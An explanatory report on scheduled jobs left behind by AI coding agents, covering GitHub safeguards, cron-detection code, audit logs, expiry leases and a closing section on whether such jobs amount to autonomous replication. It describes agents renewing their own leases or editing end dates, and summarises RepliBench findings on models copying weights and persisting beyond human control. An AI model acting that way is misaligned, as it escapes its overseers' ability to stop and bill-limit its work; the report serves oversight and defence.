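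GitHub's other recent restrictions mainly cover events that outsiders can cause. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) calls workflows started by `push` or `schedule` trusted. Before that change, an outsider could sometimes place malicious files in the cache, a store of reusable files, through a workflow that responded to their pull request or comment. A scheduled job might later restore those files and run them. GitHub now gives workflows triggered by outsiders read-only access to the default branch's cache, although a workflow's author can opt out. The change protects scheduled jobs from this tampering but doesn't include a check on whether a schedule should exist.

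The same is true of a default that GitHub plans to enforce from 2 December 2026, having earlier set a different date. It will block the `pull_request_target` event in public repositories that have no event policy of their own. Until then, it operates in evaluate mode. The event runs a workflow from the default branch, with access to secrets, in response to a pull request that may come from a stranger. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the event becomes dangerous when the workflow also fetches and runs the stranger's code.

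The default doesn't affect scheduled workflows, but it matters to an owner who writes an event rule for them. GitHub doesn't replace an existing event policy with its default, so the owner of a public repository with a custom policy should also specify whether `pull_request_target` is allowed.

GitHub's plans for 2026 also include scoped secrets, which would tie a credential to a particular branch, environment or workflow. GitHub intends to withhold the credential from modified or unexpected workflows. An unwanted scheduled job would still start and use machine time, but if the key for model calls were properly scoped, the job couldn't use it to run up charges.

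### The automatic hold on suspicious runs

Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has also held some workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. A held run doesn't start until a collaborator with write access approves it. GitHub applies the hold automatically, but only to public repositories on github.com. The collaborator has to approve the run in an authenticated web session, so an attacker with a stolen token or an agent with only an API token shouldn't be able to release it.

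GitHub hasn't disclosed the detection signals, the thresholds or the expected rate of false alarms, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). The announcement neither mentions nor excludes scheduled runs. GitHub designed the hold for workflows that attackers push with stolen credentials. A leftover upload test has little in common with those, and because it isn't malicious, even a perfect detector of malicious code wouldn't stop it.

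The detector is also imperfect at its intended purpose. The November attack came more than three months after the hold began, and Cybernews reports about 1,970 publicly visible cases in which the malicious workflow ran and exposed credentials. The attackers typically reversed their change within a minute, which left little time to review and release a held run, so most of those runs probably started without a hold. Neither article reports how many other runs GitHub stopped, so the detector's success rate is unknown.

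When GitHub does hold a run, TechRepublic advises the reviewer to check who started it, what changed in the workflow directory, which permissions it requests, and whether it downloads or executes unfamiliar code. Reviewers should pass unclear cases to someone else rather than approve them just to clear the queue. For a recurring job, they would also need to ask how often it runs and who will stop it.

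### Will the reviewer notice the schedule?

Most of these gates depend on a person, and people may approve long agent-written changes without reading them. If Copilot changes 900 lines of test code and adds a ten-line workflow file, a reviewer may read the summary, see that the tests pass, and merge without opening the workflow file. Requiring the file's owner to approve the change helps only if the owner opens the file.

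Some evidence suggests inattention, but it doesn't show how closely people read what they approve. When Help Net Security reported on the November attack, 92% of the attackers' test pull requests were still open. The security company Aikido told Cybernews that this suggests most owners hadn't noticed them. But the attack had begun only two days before the report, and about five-sixths of the pull requests were in repositories belonging to the compromised accounts, some of which may have been inactive.

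A schedule in an ignored pull request never starts on GitHub, so the danger comes from reviewers who merge too readily. Reviewers plausibly do this, especially with long changes, but the available figures don't show how often. Ghaleb found that maintainers merged about two-thirds of agents' changes to build configuration, but many of those changes may have deserved to be merged.

Copilot's own checks are unlikely to stop a new schedule. GitHub has the agent check its code for security flaws, vulnerable packages and exposed secrets, and Copilot's code review provides a second opinion. A correctly written nightly test has none of these defects. A reviewer who notices the schedule can follow the link in the commit message to the agent's session log, which may show whether anybody asked for a recurring job.

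The best reply to the objection is that a program can find the schedule. On GitHub, a cron line always belongs to the `schedule` entry under `on`, however long the rest of the change is. GitHub applied the same idea when it named a risky option `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. It says the name is meant to be easy to spot in code review and automated analysis.

A check can compare each workflow file in the pull request with the version on the default branch. This Python function collects a file's cron lines, and the last line of the example finds the new ones:

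```python
import yaml

def cron_lines(text):
    workflow = yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.BaseLoader) or {}
    events = workflow.get("on", {})
    if not isinstance(events, dict):
        return set()
    return {entry["cron"] for entry in events.get("schedule", [])}

added = cron_lines(proposed_file) - cron_lines(current_file)
```

For the flaky-test repair, `current_file` is empty and `added` contains `17 3 * * *`. The check can then post a message such as "This change starts a job 365 times a year and sets no end date." Tools that check workflow files already calculate the interval between runs to catch schedules that are too frequent, so the count isn't hard to produce.

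Such messages should be rare enough for people to read. At the 7% rate of configuration changes that Ghaleb found, a team receiving 100 agent pull requests a month would see at most about seven messages, and probably far fewer.

An agent could alter or delete a check stored in the same repository as its schedule, because GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposed merge for an ordinary pull request event. To protect the check, an organisation can keep it in a separate repository and make it compulsory with a ruleset. GitHub's *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger* (2023) describes such rules, which require a successful workflow run before a merge. A failed check could then block the merge until a member of the build team confirmed that the schedule was wanted.

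A check for cron lines won't detect a workflow that dispatches itself, or a change to a script that an existing schedule runs. It also misses schedules in Terraform and Kubernetes files unless the team adds rules for those formats. The build team can still confirm a schedule without much thought, though it would be answering a specific question about a recurring job instead of searching for ten lines among 900.

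## How can leftover schedules be found?

A schedule that gets past a reviewer keeps running until someone finds and stops it. An owner can search for the file that contains it, search for traces of its runs, or compare what existed before and after an agent's session. Each method misses some jobs that another would catch, and the owner can't tell from any of them whether someone still needs the job.

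### Reading every workflow file

An inventory lists all the recurring jobs an organisation has declared. On GitHub, a program can build one by reading the workflow files on the default branch of every repository. GitHub's own list of workflows gives each workflow's name, path, state and dates, as GitHub documents, but not its trigger, so the program has to open each file. The listed state helps to separate active workflows from those that someone has switched off.

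The program should record dispatch triggers as well as cron lines, because a workflow can restart itself without a schedule. Most workflows with a dispatch trigger run only when a person asks for them, so those entries need checking against the run records. With invented entries, part of an inventory could look like this:

| Workflow file | Trigger | Scheduled runs a year | Trigger last changed by | Owner |
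|---|---|---|---|---|
| `security-scan.yml` | `0 5 * * 1` | 52 | A member of the build team | Build team |
| `nightly-upload-test.yml` | `17 3 * * *` | 365 | Copilot | Unknown |
| `diagnose.yml` | `workflow_dispatch` | None | A former colleague | Unknown |

Git, the program that stores a repository's history, can supply the name in the fourth column. This command shows who last changed the `schedule` line and the line below it:

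```text
git blame -L '/schedule:/,+2' -- .github/workflows/nightly-upload-test.yml
```

A commit that only changes the indentation also counts as a change, so the owner may have to look through older commits to find who introduced the schedule.

Large organisations can't find leftover schedules by hand. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, a user planned nightly workflows across a company's repositories, expected one to two thousand of them, and ruled out having someone update or re-enable them individually. If a program does the search, people need to check only the schedules that have no known owner.

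An inventory of default branches misses schedules in GitLab's database, timers on unmerged Jenkins branches, and jobs left in a Kubernetes cluster. It also misses changes to what a job does if the job's cron line stays the same.

Several tools check workflow files, but for faults other than leftover schedules. The open-source checker actionlint reports invalid cron lines and schedules that run more often than GitHub's five-minute minimum. Zizmor, also open source, looks for security weaknesses such as risky triggers and excessive permissions, and GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, also looks for security flaws. None of the three appears to have a rule that reports a valid new schedule. For the upload test, zizmor could flag that the file doesn't restrict the job token, but not that the test runs every night indefinitely. These tools mostly check one version of a file, whereas finding a new schedule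 requires comparing two.

### Searching the run records

GitHub keeps a record of each run, including the event that started it. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow runs*, anyone who can read a repository can list its runs and filter them by event. This request asks for the scheduled runs of three days:

```text
GET /repos/example-org/shop/actions/runs?event=schedule&created=2026-10-01..2026-10-03
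```

A filtered search returns at most 1,000 runs. A workflow that starts every five minutes produces that many in about three and a half days, so a program has to split a longer period into several searches. Each record also has a run number, which counts the runs of that workflow. If the upload test has reached number 400 and only the schedule starts it, it has been running for more than a year.

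An inventory of cron lines would miss runs that recur without one. These runs are harder to recognise because GitHub labels them as dispatches, but their timing can reveal them. People start workflows at irregular times, mostly during working hours. If `diagnose.yml` starts 24 times a day at even intervals, including at weekends, either the workflow is restarting itself or a scheduler outside GitHub is calling it.

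A search of run records misses jobs that didn't run during the period searched. A job set for 1 January each year doesn't appear in a search of July to September, but its cron line appears in an inventory taken in any month. The same applies to a schedule that GitHub has disabled but a later edit could reactivate.

Billing data covers many repositories at once and helps an owner find expensive jobs first. It helps little with cheap jobs, such as the upload test, or with jobs that use free runners in public repositories.

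### What the audit log records, and for how long

GitHub's audit log records actions across an organisation, and only the organisation's owners can open it. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, the log covers the last 180 days and displays about three months by default. GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* gives the same 180-day period for the log that covers all of a company's organisations.

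GitHub added workflow runs to the audit log in 2021, but only for customers on the Enterprise plan. The edition of GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* for self-hosted servers lists what each entry contains. The entry for a new run includes the triggering event, the branch, the actor and a field for whether the actor is an agent. The entry for the start of a job includes the secrets that GitHub passed to the job, so an owner can start by checking the scheduled jobs that use credentials.

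The list includes events for disabling and enabling a workflow but none for adding a schedule, so an owner has to infer a new schedule from the runs it starts. Entries for new runs, completed runs and started jobs can't be found by searching in a browser. They are available only through the API, exports and streaming, which continuously copies the log to the customer's own storage. The agent field describes only the run's actor, so if a schedule runs in a person's name, the field doesn't show Copilot's part in it.

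GitHub keeps Git events, such as pushes, for only seven days. Its exports and API responses also omit pushes made in the browser or through most of GitHub's APIs. When a colleague merges the flaky-test repair in the browser, the resulting push to the default branch activates the schedule but doesn't appear in an export of Git events. The pull request still shows who merged it, and the repository's history still contains the commit.

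An organisation that needs older events can stream the log or regularly save copies through the API. GitHub also suggests webhooks, messages it sends to a customer's server when a chosen event occurs. A webhook for pushes could trigger the inventory program to reread a repository's workflow files within minutes of a merge, before the first nightly run.

### Watching outgoing connections

A scheduled job's network connections can help an owner work out what the job is for. If it contacts a language model provider every hour, somebody is probably paying for model calls. If it contacts a server that the team has retired, the job may no longer be needed.

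GitHub is testing the Actions network firewall, which logs all outbound traffic from workflow runs but doesn't block any yet. GitHub lists it as a technical preview in 2026. In March 2026, GitHub planned to link every request to the run, job, step and command that made it, so that an investigator could trace a connection back to a line in a workflow file. It also planned the Actions Data Stream, which would send run details to a customer's storage in near real time and add network activity later.

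Other ways of monitoring traffic need some setup. GitHub lets customers place GitHub-hosted runners inside a private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud and watch the traffic there (GitHub, 2024). StepSecurity, a security company, sells a monitor called Harden-Runner that records the destinations each run contacts. StepSecurity's *Workflow Runs* includes a label for workflows in which Harden-Runner isn't active, which is useful because an agent may write a new workflow file without adding the monitor.

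Traffic logs are better suited to finding stolen credentials than forgotten tests. An attack often involves a connection to an unfamiliar address. The upload test downloads the same repository and contacts the same test server every night, so a program that looks for changes in traffic is unlikely to flag it after the first few runs.

### Working out whose job it is

An owner who finds a schedule would naturally ask the person responsible about it, but GitHub's records can link several people to it. Suppose Copilot writes the upload test and a colleague merges it. Six months later, an administrator changes the repository's default branch, and a service account that tidies workflow files then reschedules the test from 3:17 to 4:17.

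| Question | Where to look | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the schedule? | The author of the commit that added it | Copilot |
| Who pushed it to the agent's branch? | Git events in the audit log, for seven days | Copilot |
| Who accepted it? | The pull request | The colleague |
| In whose name does it run? | The actor in the run record | The administrator, under GitHub's actor rules |
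| Who receives the notices? | The last change to the cron line | The service account |

The best person to ask is the colleague who merged the pull request, because the merge activated the schedule. But that colleague's name appears in neither the run record nor the latest change to the cron line. The request that started the agent's session may lead to yet another person, the developer who wanted the flaky test fixed.

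The author field of a run record can mislead because a scheduled run uses the latest commit on the branch, and the field shows who wrote that commit, who may not be the person who added the schedule. If a designer changed an icon yesterday afternoon, the record of last night's upload test lists the designer as the commit's author. The record also separates the actor from the "triggering actor", which can differ when someone re-runs a job.

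The author's name can be unreliable even on the right commit, because Git accepts whatever name and email address the committing program supplies. Owners can search GitHub's audit log for actions by Copilot, but that search doesn't find actions by an agent using a person's credentials.

According to GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs*, notices about scheduled runs initially go to the user who created the workflow. If another user changes the cron line, that user gets them instead, and if someone disables the workflow and then re-enables it, they go to that person. GitHub doesn't specify on that page whether the creator of an agent's workflow is the account that wrote the commit or the person who merged it.

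In the example, the service account therefore receives every notice, and possibly nobody reads its mail. Even a person might not hear about the upload test, because users have to switch on notifications for GitHub Actions and can choose to receive only failures. Users who choose that get no reminder of the test as long as it passes.

### Comparing before and after a session

Reconciliation is a way to find the schedules a session has added. It requires a list of the schedules declared in files and a list of live schedules, which are those that some service will act on. A snapshot is a copy of both lists at one moment.

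1. Before the session, take a snapshot of every platform that the agent's commits can reach.
2. Run the session.
3. When someone has merged or closed its pull requests and any deployment pipeline has finished, take a second snapshot.
4. List the live schedules that weren't in the first snapshot, and those that no file declares.
5. For each one, assign an owner and set an end date, or remove the job, starting with its declaration if it has one.

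Step 4 takes only a few lines of Python if each schedule is an entry in a set:

```python
def to_check(before, after):
    new = after["live"] - before["live"]
    undeclared = after["live"] - after["declared"]
    return new | undeclared
```

An entry should contain the platform, the repository or cluster, the job's name and its cron line. A change from a nightly to an hourly run then counts as a new schedule. In this example, the team has a useful security scan and a forgotten Kubernetes job whose file someone deleted last year:

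| Job | Live before | Live after | Declared in a file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly security scan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Nightly upload test | No | Yes | Yes | Listed as new |
| CronJob for a retired feature | Yes | Yes | No | Listed as undeclared |

The forgotten CronJob shows why the function makes two comparisons. The job existed before the session, so it isn't in the difference between the snapshots, and an inventory of files can't find it because its file no longer exists.

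Schedules on GitLab and CircleCI can exist without a file, so the function would list them all after each session. A team can avoid this by keeping a register of the schedules it has accepted, with an owner and end date for each, and counting those as declared.

The timing of the second snapshot matters more than the code. If the team takes it when the agent's session closes, the upload test isn't live yet, because the pull request is still waiting for review and may not be merged for weeks. A daily comparison avoids guessing the merge date, but it mixes the session's changes with everyone else's, so the team has to trace each new schedule to a commit and a session. Snapshots of Azure Pipelines and Jenkins should also cover unmerged branches.

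Reconciliation also misses an old leftover job whose file still exists, because the job is both declared and present in the first snapshot. A team therefore has to start with a full inventory and decide which existing jobs to keep. Even then, the comparison covers only the platforms the program can read. If nobody remembers that a former team connected Azure Pipelines to the repository, neither snapshot will include the Azure Pipelines schedules.

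### Why most flags can be wrong

An organisation with hundreds of schedules may want a program that flags the ones that look orphaned. It could look for months of failed runs, repositories without recent pushes, or cron lines last changed by an account that no longer exists. No published study appears to have measured how accurately these signs identify orphaned schedules.

Suppose an organisation has 900 schedules, of which 12 are orphaned. The detector catches 95% of the orphaned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it produces these results:

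| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphaned | 11.4 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Still needed | 44.4 | 843.6 | 888 |
| Total | 55.8 | 844.2 | 900 |

The detector flags about 56 of the 900 schedules, but only 11 of those are orphaned, so about one flag in five is right. It is rarely wrong about any single schedule, but there are 74 times as many needed schedules as orphaned ones, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones. If 450 of the 900 schedules were orphaned, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. To judge how far to trust a flag, an organisation needs to know how common its orphaned schedules are as well as the detector's error rates.

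A program that deleted every flagged schedule would therefore remove four useful schedules for every orphaned one. If the 11 orphaned schedules were all like the upload test, deleting them would save about $4 a month. But one of the 44 useful schedules might run a backup or a security scan, and losing it could cost far more. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of useful schedules, or roughly one in 700.

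A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 11 orphaned schedules and two needed ones flagged, so 83% of the remaining flags would be right. But the mistakes are likely to overlap. A finished project that publishes daily data may have no recent pushes and an author who has left, both of which would wrongly make its schedule look orphaned.

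A flag is better treated as a reason to ask someone about the job. Fifty-six questions are manageable, though 900 probably aren't. The owner can start with the jobs that cost the most or use secrets. If nobody answers, disabling the workflow is safer than deleting it, because the file stays in place and anyone who misses the job can ask for it back. Whoever re-enables it also starts receiving its notices, so the job then has a contact who can be reached.

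Disabling a schedule can be risky because a backup that doesn't run can't send a failure notice, and the team may discover the gap only when it needs the backup. The team should therefore get a warning and a waiting period before a cheap job is disabled. A shorter wait makes sense for an unexplained job that costs $403 a month. The detector also misses one orphaned schedule in 20, but an end date would eventually stop those without anyone having to find them.

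## When should a recurring job expire, and who should renew it?

GitHub automatically disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity there. The workflow files stay in place, so someone can turn the workflows back on later. This rule eventually stopped the scheduled jobs in the OpenSSL fork.

An expensive job can run up a large bill in 60 days. An hourly job that costs $0.50 in model calls per run would run 1,440 times and cost $720, even if nobody touched the repository after the first day. The nightly upload test would run 60 times, at no charge on a standard runner.

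### Why activity is a weak sign of need

The 60-day rule depends only on whether a repository is in use, so if colleagues commit every week, the upload test can run for years after the last person stopped reading its results. The rule doesn't apply to private repositories, even though those are where GitHub charges for standard runners.

The rule can also stop a job that people need. A finished library may go months without a change while other projects still depend on it. If researchers discover a flaw in one of its components during that time, GitHub may already have disabled the weekly security scan that would have reported it.

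GitHub doesn't define "repository activity" in its description of the rule. If automated commits count, a program that updates software versions every month could keep all of a repository's schedules running without anyone's involvement. Public tools also exist to prevent GitHub from disabling schedules. Some projects have good reasons to use them, but a schedule still running after 60 quiet days may not have an owner who wants it.

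### Expiry in schedulers built into agent products

Agent products with their own schedulers can base expiry on better evidence than repository activity, because they record each run's prompt, result and often its token use. These products limit different things, and several let a job run indefinitely by default.

An end date is the simplest limit. Snowflake, a data company, offers an agent called CoCo that can repeat a saved prompt on a schedule. According to Snowflake's *Automations*, a user can set a local automation, which runs on the user's own computer, to end on a chosen date or after a chosen number of runs. By default, it never ends. Only successful runs count, so an automation that always fails never reaches its run limit. CoCo also disables a local automation if its project folder disappears. A missing folder is a more direct sign that the job is no longer needed than a repository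 with no recent activity.

The coding agent Kiro has a setting that pauses a job after a chosen number of consecutive failures, or never if set to zero (*Cron & scheduling*). A separate time limit stops any single run after 30 minutes by default, and users can raise it to 24 hours. A job that doesn't reach the failure limit keeps running on its schedule until someone pauses or removes it. Like the failure limit that Bouzenia and Pradel proposed for GitHub, this setting doesn't catch jobs that succeed but aren't needed.

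Failure can also be hard to detect. Anthropic's cloud routines, which are saved prompts that run on the company's servers, show a green status when a session starts and exits without an infrastructure error. Anthropic warns that a green status doesn't mean the task succeeded. A failure counter based on it would miss a routine that accomplishes nothing.

*Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, from the AI company Nous Research, explains that scheduled runs in the company's Hermes Agent can't create, edit or remove jobs by default, which prevents runaway loops. If the user lifts this restriction, jobs created by scheduled runs appear in the same list as the user's own. After a job fails three times in a row, Hermes suggests that the user fix, pause or remove it, but keeps running it in the meantime.

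The experimental agent system Springdrift instead caps the rate of work. Its scheduler, which the agent can use to plan its own work sessions, allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour by default (Brady, 2026). Once the agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips jobs until the next window. This keeps one bad hour from becoming very expensive, but it doesn't cap total use. An agent that used its full token allowance every hour would consume 12 million tokens a day, or 4.38 billion a year.

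Recurring session tasks in Claude Code expire after seven days. Each task runs one last time and then deletes itself, so a user who wants more time has to cancel and recreate it before then. The limit was three days at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. The expiry limits a task's duration but not its cost, because a task set to run every minute could start up to 10,080 times in seven days.

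Claude Code also has loops in which the agent chooses the delay before each repetition. If the agent neither schedules another repetition nor stops the loop, Anthropic's software wakes it once more about 20 minutes later and ends the loop if it still schedules nothing. Stopping by default suits a forgotten job, but the agent can choose to continue the loop until the seven-day expiry, which applies here too.

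The cloud routines last longer. Anthropic describes a switch for pausing a recurring routine but doesn't mention an end date. Routines can run at most once an hour, and each account has a daily cap on how many runs can start. Organisations that have turned on usage credits can exceed the daily cap at extra cost.

### End dates for committed schedules

A cron line in an ordinary GitHub Actions file can't have an end date, but GitHub Agentic Workflows lets users set one. Users write instructions for an agent, and a compiler turns them into a workflow file. According to GitHub's *Ephemerals*, an optional `stop-after` setting prevents new runs after a deadline but lets runs in progress finish. The value can be a date or a period such as `+7d`, with an hour as the smallest unit.

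GitHub measures the time limit from when the workflow is compiled, not from when it is merged. If a developer compiles a workflow with a seven-day limit and a colleague merges it on the eighth day, the deadline has passed before the first run. This is inconvenient, but it means a late merge can't postpone the deadline.

According to GitHub's *Triggers*, recompiling a workflow used to reset its stop time, so a developer who recompiled for an unrelated reason would also have renewed the job. GitHub now keeps the old stop time unless the developer requests a new one with a separate option.

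The deadline is still in a repository file, so an agent that can change workflow files can change the date unless the repository requires an owner's approval for that directory. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* places the check in the workflow file, in the condition for starting the agent's job, whereas GitHub enforces the 60-day rule from outside the file.

The same product can close old issues and pull requests automatically, using a maintenance workflow that runs every two to 24 hours. If someone switches that workflow off, the issues and pull requests no longer expire. Deadlines for recurring jobs are safer if the system checks them before each run, because a broken check then keeps the job from starting.

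The table compares the limits in these systems.

| System | Where the schedule is | Main limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, local automations | The user's computer | Optional end date or number of successful runs | Jobs with the default setting, "never" |
| Kiro | Kiro's scheduler | Optional pause after repeated failures | Unneeded jobs that succeed |
| Hermes Agent | Hermes' scheduler | No new jobs from scheduled runs, by default | The life of existing jobs |
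| Springdrift | Springdrift's scheduler | Cycles and tokens per hour | The total over time |
| Claude Code, session tasks | The session | Seven days | The cost within seven days |
| Claude Code, cloud routines | Anthropic's servers | Runs per day | The life of the routine |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The repository | Optional stop time | Later changes to the stop time |
| GitHub Actions | The repository | 60 days without activity, in public repositories | Private and busy repositories |

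### What a lease contains

A lease is permission to keep running until a stated date, which lapses unless someone renews it. Applied to a recurring job, it combines limits that these products mostly offer separately. Suppose a team lets an agent schedule an hourly job that sorts new bug reports during a product launch. Its lease could look like this:

| Element | In this example | What can go wrong without it |
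|---|---|---|
| Owner | The support team | Nobody receives the warnings or feels entitled to stop the job |
| Purpose | Sort bug reports during the launch | The owner can't tell when the need has ended |
| End date | Seven days after approval | A cheap job runs for years without reaching its spending cap |
| Total spending cap | $30 | An expensive job spends too much before its end date |
| Renewal by someone else | A member of the support team | The agent or the job extends its own permission |

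The owner should be a team or a role, because a named person may leave. Kiro lets an installer attach an owner key to a job it creates, which makes the job easy to identify and remove. But the key can name a piece of software, which can't judge whether the job is still useful.

The purpose should describe something that can end. "Sort bug reports" could apply forever, whereas the launch has a date. Describing the upload test as "Check the timing fix until the next release" instead of "Nightly upload test" would give the developer a reason to remove it later.

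### Applying the limits to an hourly job

If each run costs $0.50 in model calls, the seven-day lease allows 168 hourly runs, which would cost $84. The $30 cap stops the job sooner, after 60 runs, or two and a half days. If the team also counts the $0.06 that ten minutes on a standard runner would cost, only 53 runs fit under the cap.

The system that enforces the lease needs only a short check before each run:

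```python
def may_start(now, end_date, spent, run_limit, total_cap):
    return now < end_date and spent + run_limit <= total_cap
```

`run_limit` is the most a single run may spend, and it matters because costs vary. In one week, GitHub reported three runs of a workflow that sorts issues. Two finished in under 42 seconds because they had nothing to do. The third, a scheduled run, took 18 turns, used 817,000 tokens and then failed. A cap based on the average run could let one run like that overspend.

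Suppose a run normally costs $0.50 but is allowed to spend up to $2. The check starts a run only if at least $2 of the $30 cap is left, so it allows 57 normal runs and stops at $28.50. The team can't use the last $1.50, but no run can push spending past the cap.

The check also depends on up-to-date spending figures. GitHub's *Cost Management* explains that GitHub can't calculate model charges in dollars for agentic workflows that use the Copilot engine. If figures are missing or late, the system can count runs and assume that each one spent its maximum. With a $2 maximum per run, the $30 cap would allow 15 runs.

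The spending cap has to cover the whole life of the job. If the total resets with each weekly renewal, a job with a $30 cap can spend $1,560 in 52 weeks without exceeding it. Whoever renews the lease should see the total spent so far and explicitly decide whether to raise the cap.

### Who renews the lease

If the agent or the job can renew the lease, the end date has little effect. An hourly job that renewed its own lease every week would cost as much as one with no lease. The agent may also misjudge whether the job is still needed. It may detect that bug reports are still arriving but not that the support team has moved to another system.

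*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends that organisations decide whether to allow routines and unattended loops, and who must approve them. The same decision should cover renewals, since a renewal permits more unattended runs.

A rule about who may renew a job also has to be enforceable. An agent working through a developer's account can often do whatever the developer can, including editing an end date in a file. It is safer to store the lease outside the repository and require the renewer to log in through a browser session that the agent can't use. GitHub already requires such a session to release suspicious runs.

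Hermes has two features that could support this arrangement. First, a user can create a job in a paused state with a recorded reason, such as "Awaiting review", so it doesn't run on schedule until someone resumes it. However, the agent can also resume jobs with its scheduling tool, so the pause doesn't guarantee that a person agreed. Second, the agent can't switch a job to a different model. A scheduler could reserve the end date and spending cap for the user in the same way.

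### How long a lease should last

A short lease reduces waste but requires more decisions. If the need for a job ends at a random moment during its lease, the job runs on for half the lease on average. The hourly job without a spending cap would then waste $42 of model calls with a seven-day lease and $540 with a 90-day lease. The upload test costs about a cent a night, so even a one-year lease would waste only about $2.

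But shorter leases require more renewal decisions. An organisation with 900 schedules would have to make 900 decisions a year with one-year leases, 3,650 with 90-day leases and about 47,000 with seven-day leases. Nobody could consider 47,000 renewals properly, so people would start approving them without thinking, which would protect the owner no better than letting the leases renew themselves.

The expiry period should therefore vary by job. Seven days suits the hourly job, which costs $12 a day. A year is reasonable for the upload test, because the staff time for one review would probably cost more than running the test. Jobs that use powerful credentials should expire sooner than their running costs alone would justify, because an attacker who took control of one could do much more harm than waste runner minutes.

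### When expiry does harm

The main objection to leases is that they can silently stop backups, security scans and certificate renewals. People rarely think about such jobs until one fails, so the owner may well ignore or miss a request to renew. The damage can also appear long after the job has stopped.

Suppose a website's certificate, which lets browsers verify the site's identity, lasts 90 days, and a scheduled job replaces it every 60 days. If the job's lease lapses the day after a replacement, the website works normally for another 89 days. After that, browsers start warning visitors away, and by then everyone may have forgotten that the lease lapsed. A stopped security scan can be even harder to notice, because people may take the lack of new alerts to mean that there are no new problems.

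Whether a lapsed job should stop depends on how likely it is to be unneeded and on the cost of each mistake. Stopping is the better choice if:

> chance that the job is unneeded > loss from a wrongful stop ÷ (loss from a wrongful stop + spending saved by a correct stop)

Suppose a backup costs $5 a year. If the company would lose $50,000 without it and has a 1% chance of needing it that year, the expected loss from wrongly stopping it is $500. The company should stop the backup only if it is at least 99% sure that nobody needs it. For the hourly job, a correct stop saves $360 a month. If a wrongful stop costs the support team $200 in extra work before they notice, stopping the job makes sense when the chance that it is unneeded is above about 36%.

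Warnings can often keep the scheduler from stopping jobs that are still needed, and an unanswered warning is some evidence that nobody needs the job. The scheduler should send warnings to a team rather than one person, well before the end date, and it has to confirm that they arrive. Hermes records a failure to deliver a job's output separately from a failure of the job itself, and a lease system could do the same for its warnings. But frequent warnings lose their effect, and even a warning that arrives may reach people who don't know what the job does.

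Different classes of job can have different consequences when a lease lapses:

| Class | Example | If nobody renews the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Hourly sorting of bug reports | Stop new runs at the end date |
| Cheap and convenient | Nightly upload test | Pause after several warnings, and delete months later |
| Protective | Backup, security scan or certificate renewal | Keep running, and ask more senior people until someone decides |

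These classes create a weakness, because anyone who wants a job to last can call it protective. An agent might do so in good faith, since an upload test does protect users from faulty uploads. A person should therefore assign the class, based on the likely damage from a missed run rather than the job's name. The list of protective jobs also needs regular review, or it will accumulate jobs that no longer protect anything.

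Pausing a job before deleting it makes a mistake easier to reverse, but it doesn't recover all the missed work. When a user resumes a paused job in Hermes, the scheduler by default replaces all the missed runs with a single run. After a ten-day pause, a nightly backup would save the current data once, but the versions from the missed nights would be gone. If a job's missed runs can't be made up later, its owner has to decide whether to renew it before the lease ends.

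If protective jobs keep running after a lapse, some unneeded ones will too. At $5 a year, that is a small price for the protection. But a security scan that calls a model every hour can cost as much as the bug-report job, so it also needs a spending cap. Before the scan reaches the cap, the scheduler could switch it from hourly to daily, cutting its model costs from $12 to $0.50 a day while the owners decide whether to keep it.

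## Is a leftover schedule a form of autonomous replication?

A leftover schedule is not autonomous replication, but it has one part of it, which is that it keeps running without human help. A system that replicates autonomously also obtains resources and copies itself to new computers without human help. The nightly upload test runs in one repository at the repository owner's expense and contains no AI system that could copy itself. Other leftover jobs come closer, such as one that calls a language model every hour or one that can write new workflow files.

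Some published definitions would exclude even those jobs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the agent's application code, its runtime environment and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without its developer. An agent that commits a schedule doesn't copy its weights anywhere.

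*SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), grades models on separate scales for replication and persistence. A leftover schedule has some persistence but no replication.

### What an agent needs in order to replicate

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, is a more detailed breakdown from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It divides the abilities an agent would need to replicate across the internet into parts small enough to test, giving 86 tasks in 20 groups across four domains. The last column of the table compares each domain with what a leftover schedule provides.

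| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example task | What a leftover schedule provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power for new copies | Sign up for a cloud account | Machine time at the owner's expense |
| Obtaining weights | Copy its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move weights to another server despite security measures | Nothing |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy itself on new systems | Set up copies that can set up further copies | A new runner each time, but no copy of the agent |
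| Persistence | Keep its access to the machines and stay out of human control for long periods | Build a control system for a network of machines | Repeated runs until someone stops them |

A schedule is only partly persistent in this sense, because it keeps starting new runs but does nothing to stay out of human control. If the developer deletes the workflow file for the upload test, the test stops.

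Black and colleagues found that models could rent machines from cloud providers, write self-propagating programs and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. The models had trouble passing the identity checks that financial services require and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

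Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in those tests, which date from the second quarter of 2025. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a score of 50% means that a single attempt succeeds about 7% of the time.

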